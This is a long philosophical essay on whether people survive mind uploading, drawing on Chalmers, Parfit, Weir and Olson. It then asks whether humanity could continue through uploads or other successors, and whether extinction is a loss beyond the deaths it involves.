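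If a scan leaves Ruth unharmed, animalism implies that the person who goes home is Ruth and the upload is somebody else, which is the most natural verdict. Psychological theorists have to add a condition to their theory to reach the same verdict.

### A fact that no scan would record

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, describes a "hemisphere upgrade" in which surgeons replace half of your brain with powerful silicon circuits. Someone will wake up with the remaining half of your brain and many of your traits. You naturally ask whether that person will be you, and it seems there must be a definite answer, because either you or someone else will have the experience of waking up, and nobody can half wake up as you. On the further-fact view, which Weir calls the intuitive one, there is a definite answer. Identity is all or nothing, and it is a further fact beyond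 all the physical and psychological ones. Some who hold this view explain identity by an indivisible soul, while others treat it as a basic fact.

The view does not rule out uploading, because a soul might in principle go anywhere, but for the same reason it gives no grounds for expecting the soul to go to the computer. Weir sees no reason to believe that a soul would move to a replica when the original dies. If technicians ran Ruth's scan twice, at most one upload would be her, but both would be equally sure they were Ruth. Some transhumanists hope that a superintelligent AI will work out which procedures preserve identity. Weir doubts that more computing power would help, because researchers lack data on the movements of souls. Unlike religious believers, who can trust God to bring them safely to the next world, transhumanists have to rely on engineers.

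On this view, some definite number of today's people would be alive in a world of uploads, perhaps eight billion or perhaps zero, but nobody could find out what it was.

| Theory | Destructive scan, run once | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan, run twice | How many of today's people are alive in a world of uploads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | The person survives | The person survives | The person ceases to exist, and two new people begin | Everyone whose emulation never branches |
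| Animalism | The person dies | The person dies when the body does, if not before | The person dies | None |
| Further fact | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | At most one upload is the person | A definite number that nobody can discover |

### Chalmers's arguments for and against

Chalmers tries to make progress without first choosing a theory, and ends up with two good arguments for opposite conclusions.

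His pessimistic argument starts with the harmless scan that leaves BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It is natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends because he is Dave and DigiDave is not. Destructive uploading differs only in that it destroys the original. If DigiDave was not Dave while the original was alive, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn him into Dave. The conclusion is that destructive uploading kills Dave.

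The optimistic argument starts with gradual replacement. Suppose that each month surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. Let Dave₀ be the original and Daveₙ the person after *n* months. If

Daveₙ₊₁ = Daveₙ for every *n* from 0 to 99,

then Dave₁₀₀ = Dave₀, and the person with a wholly artificial brain is Dave. To resist, someone has to say that one of the steps killed him. But the surgeons could make the steps smaller, down to a single neuron, and if losing one neuron can kill a person, then the ordinary death of brain cells may be killing us all the time. One could say instead that Dave survives each step only to a large degree and so fades away over the hundred months. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then be gradually killing us too.

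Chalmers thinks the case for Dave's survival is strongest if Dave stays awake. He then has a single stream of consciousness throughout the replacements, which Chalmers takes as very strong evidence that he remains one person. Chalmers next imagines speeding up the procedure. If Dave survives when it takes a hundred months, he should survive when it takes hours, minutes or seconds. Replacing the whole brain at once is the limit of this series, so perhaps Dave survives that as well.

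The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers thinks that the optimist's best reply to the pessimistic argument is to treat the harmless scan as branching, in which Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave without being identical to either. It is then awkward to decide which of them owns Dave's house. The pessimist's best reply to the optimistic argument is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its owners replace its planks one at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

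Chalmers is instinctively optimistic, though he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and would happily choose it over staying in an increasingly slow biological body. A society that wanted to bring as many people as possible into the new world would therefore have reason to wait for gradual replacement, even if destructive scanning became available first.

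Weir thinks even the case for surviving gradual replacement is weak. He says he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but it does not follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would keep the brain working. But concluding that the person survives requires assuming that a person survives wherever the brain's functions do, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. He also borrows two objections from the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider. The first is that Dave's family would accept any replica they could not tell from him, so their acceptance is weak evidence that he survived. The second is that even if there were consciousness at every moment, Dave's might have given way at some point to someone else's.

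These objections are good reasons not to use the argument to convert people. Someone who already accepts the psychological continuity view will grant every step and learn from Chalmers that the speed of uploading probably makes no difference. An animalist will say that Dave died at some point during the process, and won't be troubled that nobody noticed.

### Why Parfit thinks identity is not what matters

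Parfit accepted that survival consists only of continuity, but argued that survival matters less than people suppose. His argument from branching, put in terms of uploading, goes as follows.

1. Technicians scan Ruth destructively and start one upload, on Computer 1. It is psychologically continuous with her, and nothing has branched, so it is Ruth. Suppose that this is as good for her as ordinary survival.
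2. Now suppose that they also start an upload on Computer 2. The two uploads cannot both be Ruth, because they are not the same person as each other. It cannot be that only one of them is, because neither has the better claim. So neither is Ruth, and she no longer exists.
3. Ruth's relation to the upload on Computer 1 is exactly as it was before. It has the same memories, which came from her in the same way, and Computer 2 has taken nothing from it.
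4. If that relation gave Ruth everything worth having when there was one upload, it still does when there are two. She has therefore lost her identity without losing anything that matters, so identity was not what mattered.

What matters, according to Parfit, is the continuity itself. (Thornley's puzzle about Lefty and Righty starts from the same thought.)

Parfit has another argument that does not involve copies. Continuity comes in degrees, as in the hemisphere upgrade, so somebody has to decide how much is enough to count as the same person. That decision is partly arbitrary, as it is when historians decide whether a conquered nation is still the same nation. Nothing important to Ruth could depend on an arbitrary decision about a word.

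If Parfit is right, the question of whether an uploaded person survived may have no deep answer. Suppose we know everything about Ruth's scan, including how the machine recorded her brain and how each of the upload's memories depends on one of hers. There is then nothing left to discover, and we only have to decide whether to call the result survival. But her family could still check the facts about continuity, such as whether the upload remembers her wedding, whether it still intends to finish her book, and whether the technicians lost her memories of the last five years.

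The number of survivors also becomes less important. Suppose all eight billion people upload, and technicians start one upload from each of half the scans and two from each of the rest. By the rule against branching, four billion people have survived and four billion have ceased to exist. On Parfit's view, nothing worse has happened to the second group than to the first. Someone with a person-affecting view who counted four billion deaths here would be counting something that Parfit thinks does not matter.

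Ruth's bet from the earlier calculation changes as well. She no longer needs the probability that the upload will be her. If the scan is faithful, and it makes no difference that a machine produced the upload, her relation to the upload is as strong as her relation to the woman who would otherwise have woken in her bed. She is then choosing between 40 years and 1,400 years of the same kind of continuity. However, Parfit thinks that concern should weaken as the connections do, so she might care very little about the last few centuries.

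Some philosophers have tried to accept Parfit's account of identity while still holding that identity matters. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes but cares nothing for square faces, and then learns that a cube is a solid with six of them. Sosa thinks this person should keep valuing cubes and so start valuing such solids, and that we should likewise start valuing continuity that does not branch. Weir answers with someone who values amethyst because she believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, she may reasonably value it less. Weir's comparison seems closer, because most people who want to survive believe they want something more than a chain of memories.

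David Lewis proposed that when a person seems to split, there were two people all along, who shared a body and a mind until the scan. On this view, both survive. If technicians ran everyone's scan twice, all of today's people would survive as uploads, and there would have been sixteen billion of them before the scan. If somebody later destroyed Computer 2, the person running on it would die, though someone continuous with her earlier life would still be running on Computer 1. Before the scan, she could not have wanted her own survival rather than the other person's, because the two shared every thought. Lewis conceded that people in such cases can rationally want only that somebody continuous with them survives, which is close to Parfit's view.

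Olson disputes Parfit's conclusion with a thought experiment in which kidnappers scan you harmlessly, start an upload, and let you choose whether they torture the upload or the person with your body. If psychological continuity were all that mattered, a selfish person would be indifferent, but Olson would much rather they tortured the upload. He would also worry far less about someone secretly scanning him tonight and torturing the upload than about being tortured himself when he wakes up.

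Most people would probably choose as Olson does. This is some evidence that they care about their bodies or about a further fact. But nobody has yet had to live with a copy, and a habit of worrying about one particular body could produce the same reaction. Olson himself is not very confident about it. A Parfitian also has to explain why the upload, who remembers making the choice, should not feel betrayed by its former self.

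### Weir's dilemma

Weir uses Parfit's argument against people who look forward to being uploaded. They hope to escape death and enjoy a far better life, which assumes that it matters a great deal whether the person who enjoys that life is them. If Parfit is right, it matters that much only on the further-fact view. But when asked why the upload would be them, transhumanists usually give the continuity theory's answer, that a person is a set of memories, values and dispositions which the computer would preserve. On that theory they could survive uploading, but they would lose the ordinary reason to want it. They would keep that reason if the further-fact view were true, but would then have no assurance that the upload would be them.

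Weir considers three responses. One is to keep the continuity theory and show that survival would still matter if it were true, as Sosa and Lewis tried to do. Another is to keep the further-fact view and show that people would survive uploading anyway. He thinks Chalmers's argument for this is the best available but not good enough.

The third way out is to find a reason for becoming posthuman that does not depend on our own survival. Bostrom hinted at one in 2005, when he wrote that people might be satisfied if some parts or aspects of themselves survived and flourished, even if they no longer counted as the same person. On this view, Ruth would value the upload because it carried on her memories and plans, whether or not it was her.

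Weir accepts that this is coherent but expects it to appeal to far fewer people, because many of us have little interest in future people who remember our lives but are not us. He would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles, and he finds the thought of leaving digital replicas of himself unsettling. Transhumanists would also have to give up much of their rhetoric. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" comes from "Your Possible Future Self" and invites readers to choose that self's wonderful life, and many transhumanists call death a great tragedy. Neither appeal works if identity does not matter. Finally, anyone who does value continuity has a reason to change as little as possible, which is hard to reconcile with becoming a superintelligence.

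For someone choosing between an upload and death, the dilemma is less damaging than Weir suggests. If Parfit is right, continuity is all Ruth can hope for overnight, just as it is with an upload, and she still looks both ways before crossing the road. Whatever reason she has to do that is also a reason to prefer being uploaded to dying. But her own survival would no longer have special urgency, so she would have less reason to spend a fortune on a scan when the money could help strangers.

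Some reasons of the third kind do not depend on continuity with any particular person. Someone who holds the impersonal view can want a world of uploads because it would contain a vast number of good lives, and someone who follows Adams can want it because the uploads would carry on our shared work. Weir leaves it to transhumanists to look for such alternatives. These reasons avoid his objection about replicas, since they don't require anyone to care about her own upload in particular. But they are reasons for wanting uploads to exist, and would not persuade many people to be uploaded themselves.

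### How philosophers vote

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, included all these questions. Its *Survey Results* give the percentage of respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Answers | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| What is personal identity? | Psychological view 43.7%, biological view 19.1%, further-fact view 14.9% | 1,615 |
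| Is a teletransporter that uses new matter survival or death? | Survival 35.2%, death 40.1% | 1,575 |
| Is replacing a brain with a digital emulation survival or death? | Survival 27.5%, death 54.2% | 1,016 |

The psychological view is easily the most popular, yet respondents rejected uploading by about two to one. Doubt about machine consciousness may partly explain this, since respondents were not asked to assume that the emulation was conscious. Only 39 per cent of the 1,092 who answered another question thought that some future AI systems would be conscious. Somebody who thinks an emulation would have no experiences can accept the psychological view and still answer "death". The teletransporter may have done better because it produces a living body.

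Philosophers' views on survival vary with their theory of personal identity. Chalmers reports figures from the 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which asked about teletransportation but not uploading. Holders of the psychological view favoured survival over death by 67 per cent to 22, while holders of the biological view favoured death by 70 per cent to 12. Those who accepted a further fact, a theory that leaves the matter open, were more evenly split, with 47 per cent choosing death and 33 per cent survival.

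A vote like this shows that philosophers disagree, that none of the main theories is a fringe opinion, and that believers in uploading cannot claim expert agreement. It is weaker evidence about who is right. In 2020 fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited took part, and most of those who answered the uploading question had volunteered for extra questions. The wording covered both gradual and destructive methods, although Chalmers thinks the gradual method is much safer. The choice between "survival" and "death" also fits Parfit's view poorly, because he thinks the facts may not favour either word.

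Philosophers have never been able to check a prediction about personal identity, so they have no record of success to support using the 27 per cent as Ruth's probability of surviving the scan.

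## Whether humanity can survive if none of its members does

Suppose everyone uploads and nobody survives it, either because people are organisms or because careless technicians start two uploads from every scan. Humanity outlived everyone who was alive in 1850, but those people left children who were undoubtedly human. Philosophers disagree about whether uploads could continue humanity as those children did, and whether we can answer that without first settling what each of us is.

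### Forests and nations

Finneron-Burns thinks that humanity can outlive its members if new ones replace them, as a forest outlives its trees if people keep replanting it. A universal destructive upload would replace everyone at once, like felling a whole forest and replanting it with a cutting from every tree. Most people would probably call the result the same forest. The comparison is less helpful for deciding whether uploads are the right kind of replacement. Replacing every oak with a steel model would destroy the forest, however accurate the models were, and someone who thinks that humans are essentially organisms will see uploads as replacements of that kind.

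Nations are a more useful comparison, because their survival has several parts. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) writes that a nation's survival just consists in demographic, territorial, cultural and political continuities. Parfit (1973) had earlier used the example of the Norman Conquest, which weakened such continuities so much that it may be unclear whether the same nation existed afterwards. These continuities are matters of degree, even though "Is it the same nation?" sounds like a yes or no question. A historian who knew exactly how far each one had weakened would have nothing left to discover about whether the nation survived.

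Parfit explains his view of personal identity by comparing people to nations. Those who believe that personal identity involves a further fact reject the comparison, but he observes that they agree with him about nations. Someone who thinks Ruth's survival depends on a soul does not think England has one. This agreement is the best argument for treating the survival of individuals and the survival of humanity as separate questions. Even if Ruth's survival depended on something no scan could record, humanity's survival could still be just a matter of how much of it had continued.

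The same paper describes a Replica who is not Parfit but inherits his memories and intentions, finishes his masterpiece and cares for his children. Parfit grants that this may seem little consolation to a dying man who believes in the further fact. Beside that fact, he says, the continuities look like a daytime moon beside the sun. But hardly anyone believes in a further fact about humanity, so the continuities don't seem minor by comparison in its case. Replicas who continue people's work and care for their children may therefore be enough for humanity to survive, even though such a Replica gives the dying man only part of what he wanted.

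A world of uploads would do quite well by Parfit's four measures, even if every upload were a new person. Almost all of the culture could carry over. Territory would matter less than it does now, since an upload from Lisbon could run on a computer in Norway. Political continuity would depend on whether the uploads kept any of the old governments. The demographic link would be unusual, because every member of the old population would have an upload, but no upload would have had a birth or childhood of its own. Yet a family survives when only the children remain, even though no child is the same person as either parent. If the uploads were new people, they might likewise be humanity's next generation, though an odd one that seemed to remember living its parents' lives.

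This argument assumes that humanity is enough like a nation. Parfit says elsewhere that a nation's existence involves the existence of a group of people on some territory. A nation therefore needs people, though no particular ones.

### If "humanity" means "us"

Sauchelli instead assumes that "humanity", "we" and "us" refer to the same things in debates about existential risk, since we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is ours. By "us" he means the sum of me and each of you, not a further social object with its own structure, as a nation might be. Whether humanity has survived then depends on what kind of thing each of us is.

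He thinks that writers on existential risk need a meaning of "us" wide enough to include our descendants but narrow enough to leave out dangerous machines. Suppose that damage to the environment changes our descendants until biologists would rightly assign them to a new species. They can still speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. Sauchelli suspects that at least some of these writers would deny that we had gone extinct. He therefore defines a property, which he calls *H*, that these descendants would share with us:

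A being has H if it belongs to *Homo sapiens* or is any other kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*.

The proper relation may be ancestry, though Sauchelli also allows cultural succession. An existential risk to humanity would then be a risk to the beings that have H.

People who believe in uploading cannot accept that definition, for the following reason.

1. If Ruth can survive as an upload, she can exist without being a biological organism, and so without having H.
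2. The same goes for everyone else, so a world in which nothing has H might still contain all of us.
3. If H determines who "we" are, however, we are extinct in that world.

They must therefore give up either the definition or the belief that they could survive without H. Sauchelli presumes that Bostrom shares the belief. Bostrom's own definition avoids the problem because it refers to intelligent life, not organisms. The argument still applies to anyone who expects to live on in a computer but who, when warning that machines threaten us, takes us to be essentially members of *Homo sapiens*.

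Some psychological theorists could keep a version of the definition if they think that we are minds, but that the laws of nature allow minds like ours to exist only in biological nervous systems. Sauchelli offers them H*, which also requires having such a nervous system. A critic could object that the nervous system is then only a means of having a mind, and is not what makes anybody one of us. Sauchelli replies that these theorists may be content with a definition that picks out the right beings, whatever the reason. This theory doesn't help people who hope to survive by uploading, because if it is true, a computer could never have the mental states that their survival requires.

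Animalists have trouble with Bostrom's definition too. If each of us is essentially a member of *Homo sapiens*, descendants who evolved into another species could not be one of us. Sauchelli suggests an amended view, "H-animalism", on which one of us is a living organism of any species properly related to ours. To be properly related, a later species might have to keep traits such as walking on two legs, using tools and passing on a culture. He leaves open whether this is plausible, since a property defined by an open-ended list of alternatives seems unlikely to be what we fundamentally are.

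In one of Sauchelli's cases, the environment suddenly deteriorates, and people can keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts. They might later decide to return to biological bodies. An H-animalist has to call this extinction even if every operation succeeds. Sauchelli expects many people who worry about existential risk to disagree, and thinks a psychological theory would suit them better.

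The table shows what these theories imply about Ruth and her upload.

| What each of us is | Does Ruth survive as her upload? | Could her upload be one of us? |
|---|---|---|
| An organism with H | No | No |
| A mind that needs a biological nervous system | No | No |
| A mind that could run on a computer | Yes, if the emulation never branches | Yes, whether or not it branches |

The two answers differ in the bottom row. If technicians start two uploads from Ruth's scan, then on the usual psychological theory she no longer exists, but each upload is still the kind of thing she was. Sauchelli distinguishes what we are from what makes someone the same person over time. What we are determines who can be one of us, and new people can qualify, as a baby born next year would.

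On his assumption, then, if Ruth survives as her upload, the upload is one of us, because Ruth is. If she does not survive, the upload may still be one of us. So humanity would survive as long as any person did, and it could survive even if no one now alive did.

One of Sauchelli's examples seems to blur this distinction. He suggests that if our survival depends on memory, any event that broke the chains of memory in everyone at once may have to count as an existential risk. On that view, the event would end the existence of everyone now alive. But their brains would keep working and presumably form new memories, so there would soon be eight billion new minds of the same kind as ours. We would be extinct only if "we" means the particular people alive at the time, and in that sense the humanity of 1850 is already extinct.

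### Which link makes a successor ours

Much depends on what "properly related" means. Our children descend from us, resemble us and inherit our culture, so parents have never had to ask which of these links makes the next generation human. Less familiar successors can have some of these links without the others.

| Successor | Descent from us | Resemblance to us | Inheritance of our culture |
|---|---|---|---|
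| An upload of a particular brain | From one person, by copying | Very close in mind, none in body | Whatever that person knew |
| A machine trained on human culture, with no single human source | From nobody in particular | Uncertain | Wide, through records |
| An intelligent species that evolves afresh after we are gone | None, though it shares ancestors with us | Possibly close in mind and body | None, unless it digs up our remains |

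Suppose that the last human dies, and ten million years later the descendants of today's crows have cities, music and physics. Even if they resembled us in every way that we admire, they would not bring humanity back, on the philosopher David Hull's account of species. In *A Matter of Individuality* (1978), included in Sober's *Conceptual Issues in Evolutionary Biology* (2006), Hull argues that a species is a particular thing with a place in history, not a class of similar things.

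Gold is a class in Hull's sense. If every atom of gold vanished and new atoms with atomic number 79 formed later, they would be gold, whatever they came from. But Hull says that if a species evolved that was identical to an extinct pterodactyl in everything except its origin, it would be a new species. Similarly, a baby born today who matched Adolf Hitler in every respect, including his genes, would still be a different human being. A species is one segment of the tree of life, so once it has ended, a lineage that evolves later on another branch cannot be the same species.

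The crows, or even a later species that matched us gene for gene, would therefore replace humanity rather than continue it. Bostrom's definition would still cover them, which is why Ord finds it slightly too broad. They would also be our relatives, but that matters little. Parfit remarks that the birds outside his window are literally his cousins many times removed, and that he could reasonably leave more money to his children.

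If resemblance is not enough for humanity to survive, descent might be. Hull says that the parts of a whole need not be alike. A heart and a lung, for example, belong to the same organism. Likewise, parents and children belong to the same species because they are part of one family tree, however much they differ. He concludes that no species has an essence and that there is no such thing as human nature. A person who cannot speak or reason is as fully a member of *Homo sapiens* as anyone else.

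That result is welcome for people alive today, but it makes descent a very lenient test of who counts as humanity's successor. If our distant descendants had lost language and lived by grazing, they would still continue humanity as a line of descent, though not as a culture or as a form of intelligent life.

Not all philosophers of biology accept Hull's account. *The individuality thesis (3 ways)*, a 2016 review, restates his argument that species evolve but classes do not. Devitt (2018), in *Historical Biological Essentialism*, agrees with what he calls the consensus that a species' history is part of what makes it that species. But he argues that this historical component also requires an intrinsic one in the organisms themselves. Quarfood (1999), in *The individuality of species*, thinks that we can, but need not, regard species as individuals.

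If Devitt is right, our successors would have to resemble us in some respect as well as descend from us. The new pterodactyl would still not count as a pterodactyl, since it does not descend from the earlier ones. Quarfood's position makes it easier to define our species by its traits and count an exact duplicate as its return. Even so, most people who hoped humanity would last would probably not feel that their hope had come true if something similar appeared after a gap of ten million years.

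The trained machine is harder to classify. Millions of people wrote the material that shaped it, but it is not a copy of any of them. Hull thinks scientific theories may be historical things too, held together by descent rather than similarity. Biologists still speak of Mendelian genetics, although they soon abandoned two of the three statements Gregor Mendel considered basic and later modified the third. By the same reasoning, a machine that learned from our books and continued our arguments could belong to human culture even if it rejected most of what it had read. Hull also allows that a computer that played a human being's part in society might count as a human being from certain perspectives, though not as a member of *Homo sapiens*.

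Sauchelli's cultural successors have to appreciate and develop the culture they receive, which presumably takes a mind, so a library that only stores culture would not qualify. He accepts that artificial systems with the right mental states might be part of humanity if some functionalist theory is true, meaning that the right organisation is enough for a mind in any material. If only these systems remained, he thinks, whether their arrival had been a catastrophe would depend largely on how they came to be the only ones left. They might, for instance, have tried and failed to save us from an environmental disaster. Sauchelli doubts that current systems qualify, because he is not convinced that digital machines can have our kind of consciousness. He adds that they might still deserve moral consideration, as some animals do without being part of humanity.

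If such a machine did have experiences and cared about what it had learned, it would be rather like an immigrant who has no ancestors in a country but learns its language, takes part in its debates and eventually helps to run it. Nations often survive through such people. But they have always had natives as well, and a nation whose natives had all died would have lost most of its demographic continuity, whatever the newcomers preserved.

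No single link therefore settles whether humanity survives. Some line of influence from us does seem necessary, and humanity doesn't survive in the crows because they lack it. Beyond that, more of one link can partly make up for less of another, as with the continuities of a nation. An upload has a better claim to continue humanity than the trained machine, because both have the culture but the upload also has a human mind and comes from a particular human.

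### Whether copying a brain is a kind of reproduction

Uploads descend from us only if scanning is a form of descent. Hull describes genes and organisms as forming lineages through imperfect copying, but he adds that "there is no replication or reproduction at a distance". When a DNA molecule replicates, it splits down the middle, and each half becomes half of a new molecule. Some organisms bud off a part of themselves, while others produce eggs and sperm. In all these cases a piece of the parent becomes a piece of the offspring, but a scanner sends no piece of Ruth's brain to the computer.

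This difference may not be very important. The brain and the upload share no matter, but a chain of causes, continuous in space and time, connects them through the scanner and cables. Uploads could have ancestors in the sense that manuscripts do. Medieval scribes moved no parchment from the old book to the new one, yet scholars draw family trees of the copies.

A bigger difference is that a child receives genes and has to learn nearly everything else, whereas an upload receives a finished adult mind and no genes. Hull imagines a scientist who makes a creature from scratch that is identical to a human being in every respect, including consciousness. If the scientist then destroyed it, it would never have belonged to our species, but if it had children with ordinary people it would belong, because its genes would enter the human gene pool. Uploads have no genes to contribute, so they could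 not join *Homo sapiens* in this way. Copying a brain is a kind of descent, but it is more like copying a text than giving birth.

Uploads might later use stored genetic records to grow human bodies. If the last biological human had died by then, Hull's remark about ended segments suggests that these people would be a new species, however much they looked like us. The case is less clear than the pterodactyl's, since these people's genes would be copies of ours.

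Biologists also disagree about when one species ends and another begins, and their rules give odd results when applied to uploading. Willi Hennig recognised a new species only where a lineage splits, and held that the parent species is then extinct, however similar it is to one of its daughters. By analogy, the human line would continue if everybody uploaded together, because it would have changed without splitting, but the original line would end if a few thousand people uploaded and the rest stayed as they were. This last result is hard to believe for much the same reason as the idea that a second upload could end Ruth's existence by appearing in another room.

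Hull prefers to judge a split by how much of the old group it removes and how far it disrupts the group's organisation. When a small population on the edge of a species' range founds a new species, the parent species can persist unchanged. By that standard, a few thousand uploads would be an offshoot, and humanity would continue beside them. If everyone were uploaded, no parent population would remain, so the uploads would be the only possible continuation of humanity.

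### What holds on either account

The death of everyone now alive does not by itself end humanity, whether humanity is like a nation or is simply "us". Sauchelli's definitions allow for descendants, who are new people. On both accounts, if the uploads are the people who were scanned, something of humanity has survived with them, though the biological species has not. Neither account gives us a good reason to count the existence of the intelligent crows as our own survival.

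The accounts also agree about many worlds in which nobody survives, but their agreement depends on why nobody does. If Ruth fails to survive because technicians ran her scan twice, or because some further fact about her did not carry over, her uploads may still be minds of the same kind as ours, so both accounts allow them to continue humanity. If she fails to survive because she was an organism, Sauchelli's assumption implies that no upload could be one of us and that humanity ends with the last human body. Someone who thinks of humanity as a nation could agree that Ruth was an organism and still say that humanity had survived to a high degree, through its culture and institutions.

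That is the main remaining disagreement, and the examples of the forest and the nation do little to resolve it. Neither has ever had to survive a change in the kind of thing its members are, because trees have always been replaced by other trees and people by other people.

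## Whether the end of humanity is a loss beyond the deaths

An ordinary disaster that ended humanity would also kill everyone alive, so it is hard to tell how much of our horror is about the deaths and how much is about the end of humanity itself. Philosophers disagree about whether there would be anything to regret beyond the early deaths, pain and fear.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes the process of *going extinct* from the subsequent state of *being extinct*, roughly as one might distinguish dying from being dead. A person can fear a painful death with or without minding the thought of no longer existing. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or killed people before their time. People disagree about whether being extinct would also be bad.

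On what Torres calls *equivalence views*, human extinction is exactly as bad as the way it comes about, and the end of humanity is not a further loss. On these views, a plague that killed everybody would be the worst possible plague because it would have the most victims, and the fact that it ended humanity would not make it any worse. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last people died after full lives, nothing bad would have happened. The philosopher Jan Narveson accepts this and concludes that we have no duty to keep humanity going. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, leads to a similar conclusion. Finneron-Burns argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it did not harm the interests of living people against their will.

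On *further-loss views*, being extinct is bad apart from any deaths involved, so even a painless and voluntary extinction could be terrible. Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Torres illustrates the difference by graphing how bad a catastrophe is as it kills more and more people. On both kinds of view, the badness rises with the number of dead. When the last person dies, it levels off on an equivalence view but jumps on a further-loss view, by an amount that depends on what has been lost. Pro-extinctionists think things get better at that point, in some cases because they prefer an empty world to one with us in it. Most of them still oppose killing anyone. David Benatar, who holds that being born is always a harm, would accept extinction only if it happened because people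 stopped having children.

Those who think extinction would be a loss beyond the deaths disagree about what else would be lost. Besides future happiness and unfinished work, the loss may include the memory of people who have already died. Günther Anders, who wrote about nuclear war, thought that extinction would make all past people die a "second death", because with nobody left to remember them it would be as if they had never lived. Uploads who kept our memories would prevent this, even if they were not the same people who had been scanned.

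Extinction can still be a serious matter on an equivalence view. Torres, who holds such a view with some qualifications, thinks that dying out in a catastrophe would involve a kind of suffering that other disasters do not. People in trouble comfort one another by saying that it is not the end of the world, but the last generation could not truthfully say this. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, the only survivor of a pandemic suffers largely because no other people are left. Living people would feel this despair, so it is part of the harm of going extinct.

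That explains much of the dread without assuming any further loss. It also implies that the dread should disappear if the last people never learned they were the last, or did not mind. Anyone who still thinks the ending is bad in that case is regretting something else.

### Peace, 99 per cent and 100 per cent

In 1984 Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. With today's population of eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more. Counted in deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars.

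Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the smaller war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and everything that later generations might achieve depends on them.

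An equivalence theorist can answer that total war is worse because it kills 80 million more people and causes despair among those who see it coming. The example cannot refute this answer because it does not hold the number of deaths constant.

Parfit's verdict also needs an explanation of why the lost future was worth so much. In an abstract published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton raises a problem with measuring that worth by total happiness. Losing a utopia seems terrible and losing a dystopia does not, yet a big enough dystopia might contain more net happiness than a utopia. So the quality of the future must matter in some way that total happiness does not measure.

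### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Humanity will end at some point whatever we do, so some generation has to be the last and see its hopes cut short. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from this to Parfit's. In a passage that Handfield quotes in *A good exit*, Lenman says that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when this happens. There will be one last generation whether the end comes in 2100 or in a million years.

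Lenman does not think we should be indifferent to extinction. He compares our dismay to that of people who planned to have children and discover they cannot. Many of the things people work for need others to carry them on, so a generation that finds out it is the last loses something real, but the loss is that generation's own. Handfield makes a similar point about distance in time. If people gave up philosophy shortly after his own death, it would damage his projects much more than Plato's.

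Handfield thinks Lenman's reasoning overlooks a reason to postpone extinction, which is that doing so helps the people who would otherwise have been last. Some later generation will be last instead, but its members would not have existed without the delay, so the delay is not worse for them. Concern for particular people therefore always favours postponing. But, as Handfield recognises, this is true even if the later generations are miserable, so he adds that a population is worth having only if its members are well enough off, and that it is better if a sufficiently wretched one never exists.

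Lenman seems right that being last is a misfortune, and that delaying extinction only passes it to a later generation. But this leaves out the generations in between. A person also dies only once, whenever it happens, and we still think it better to die at eighty than at twenty because of the sixty years between. Lenman could reply that a woman who dies at twenty has lost those years, while nobody has lost the centuries in which humanity might have existed. This reply is serious, but it assumes that a loss must be a loss to someone, which further-loss theorists deny.

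### A thousand years without children

Parfit later found a case that separates the end of humanity from early death much better than a war does. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017), he supposes that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last people die after a thousand years.

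Nobody in this story dies young or acts under compulsion. A pessimist who thinks most lives are full of suffering might welcome the ending, and even an optimist might see nothing wrong with it if she holds a person-affecting view.

Parfit thinks the end of humanity would probably be very much worse than its survival, and that choosing it would be wrong. He points to what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy.

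1. An outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. A woman called Clare can conceive a child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most of us think she should wait. Yet if she doesn't, the child has no complaint, because waiting would have meant that this child never existed.
2. Being brought into existence can benefit a person. People object that a benefit has to leave you better off than you would otherwise have been. Parfit answers that some things are good in themselves. If we caused a man to exist and have fifty years of suffering, his life would be bad for him, even though there would otherwise have been no "him" to be spared it. In the same way, a happy life can be good for the person who has it.
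3. One outcome is therefore in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if they are different people. Our extra centuries would be good for us, but humanity's survival would give far greater benefits to a vast number of others.

Clare's case is convincing, but it compares two possible children, and one or the other will exist whatever she chooses. It does not show that having more people is better than having fewer, so the argument depends mostly on its second step. A critic can accept that someone with a miserable life has a reason to complain, but point out that someone who would have been happy but never exists has none. Parfit grants that this objection has force, but replies that morality is also about giving people reasons to be grateful. He meant to return to the objection, but died early on 2 January 2017, the morning after he sent the draft to a journal.

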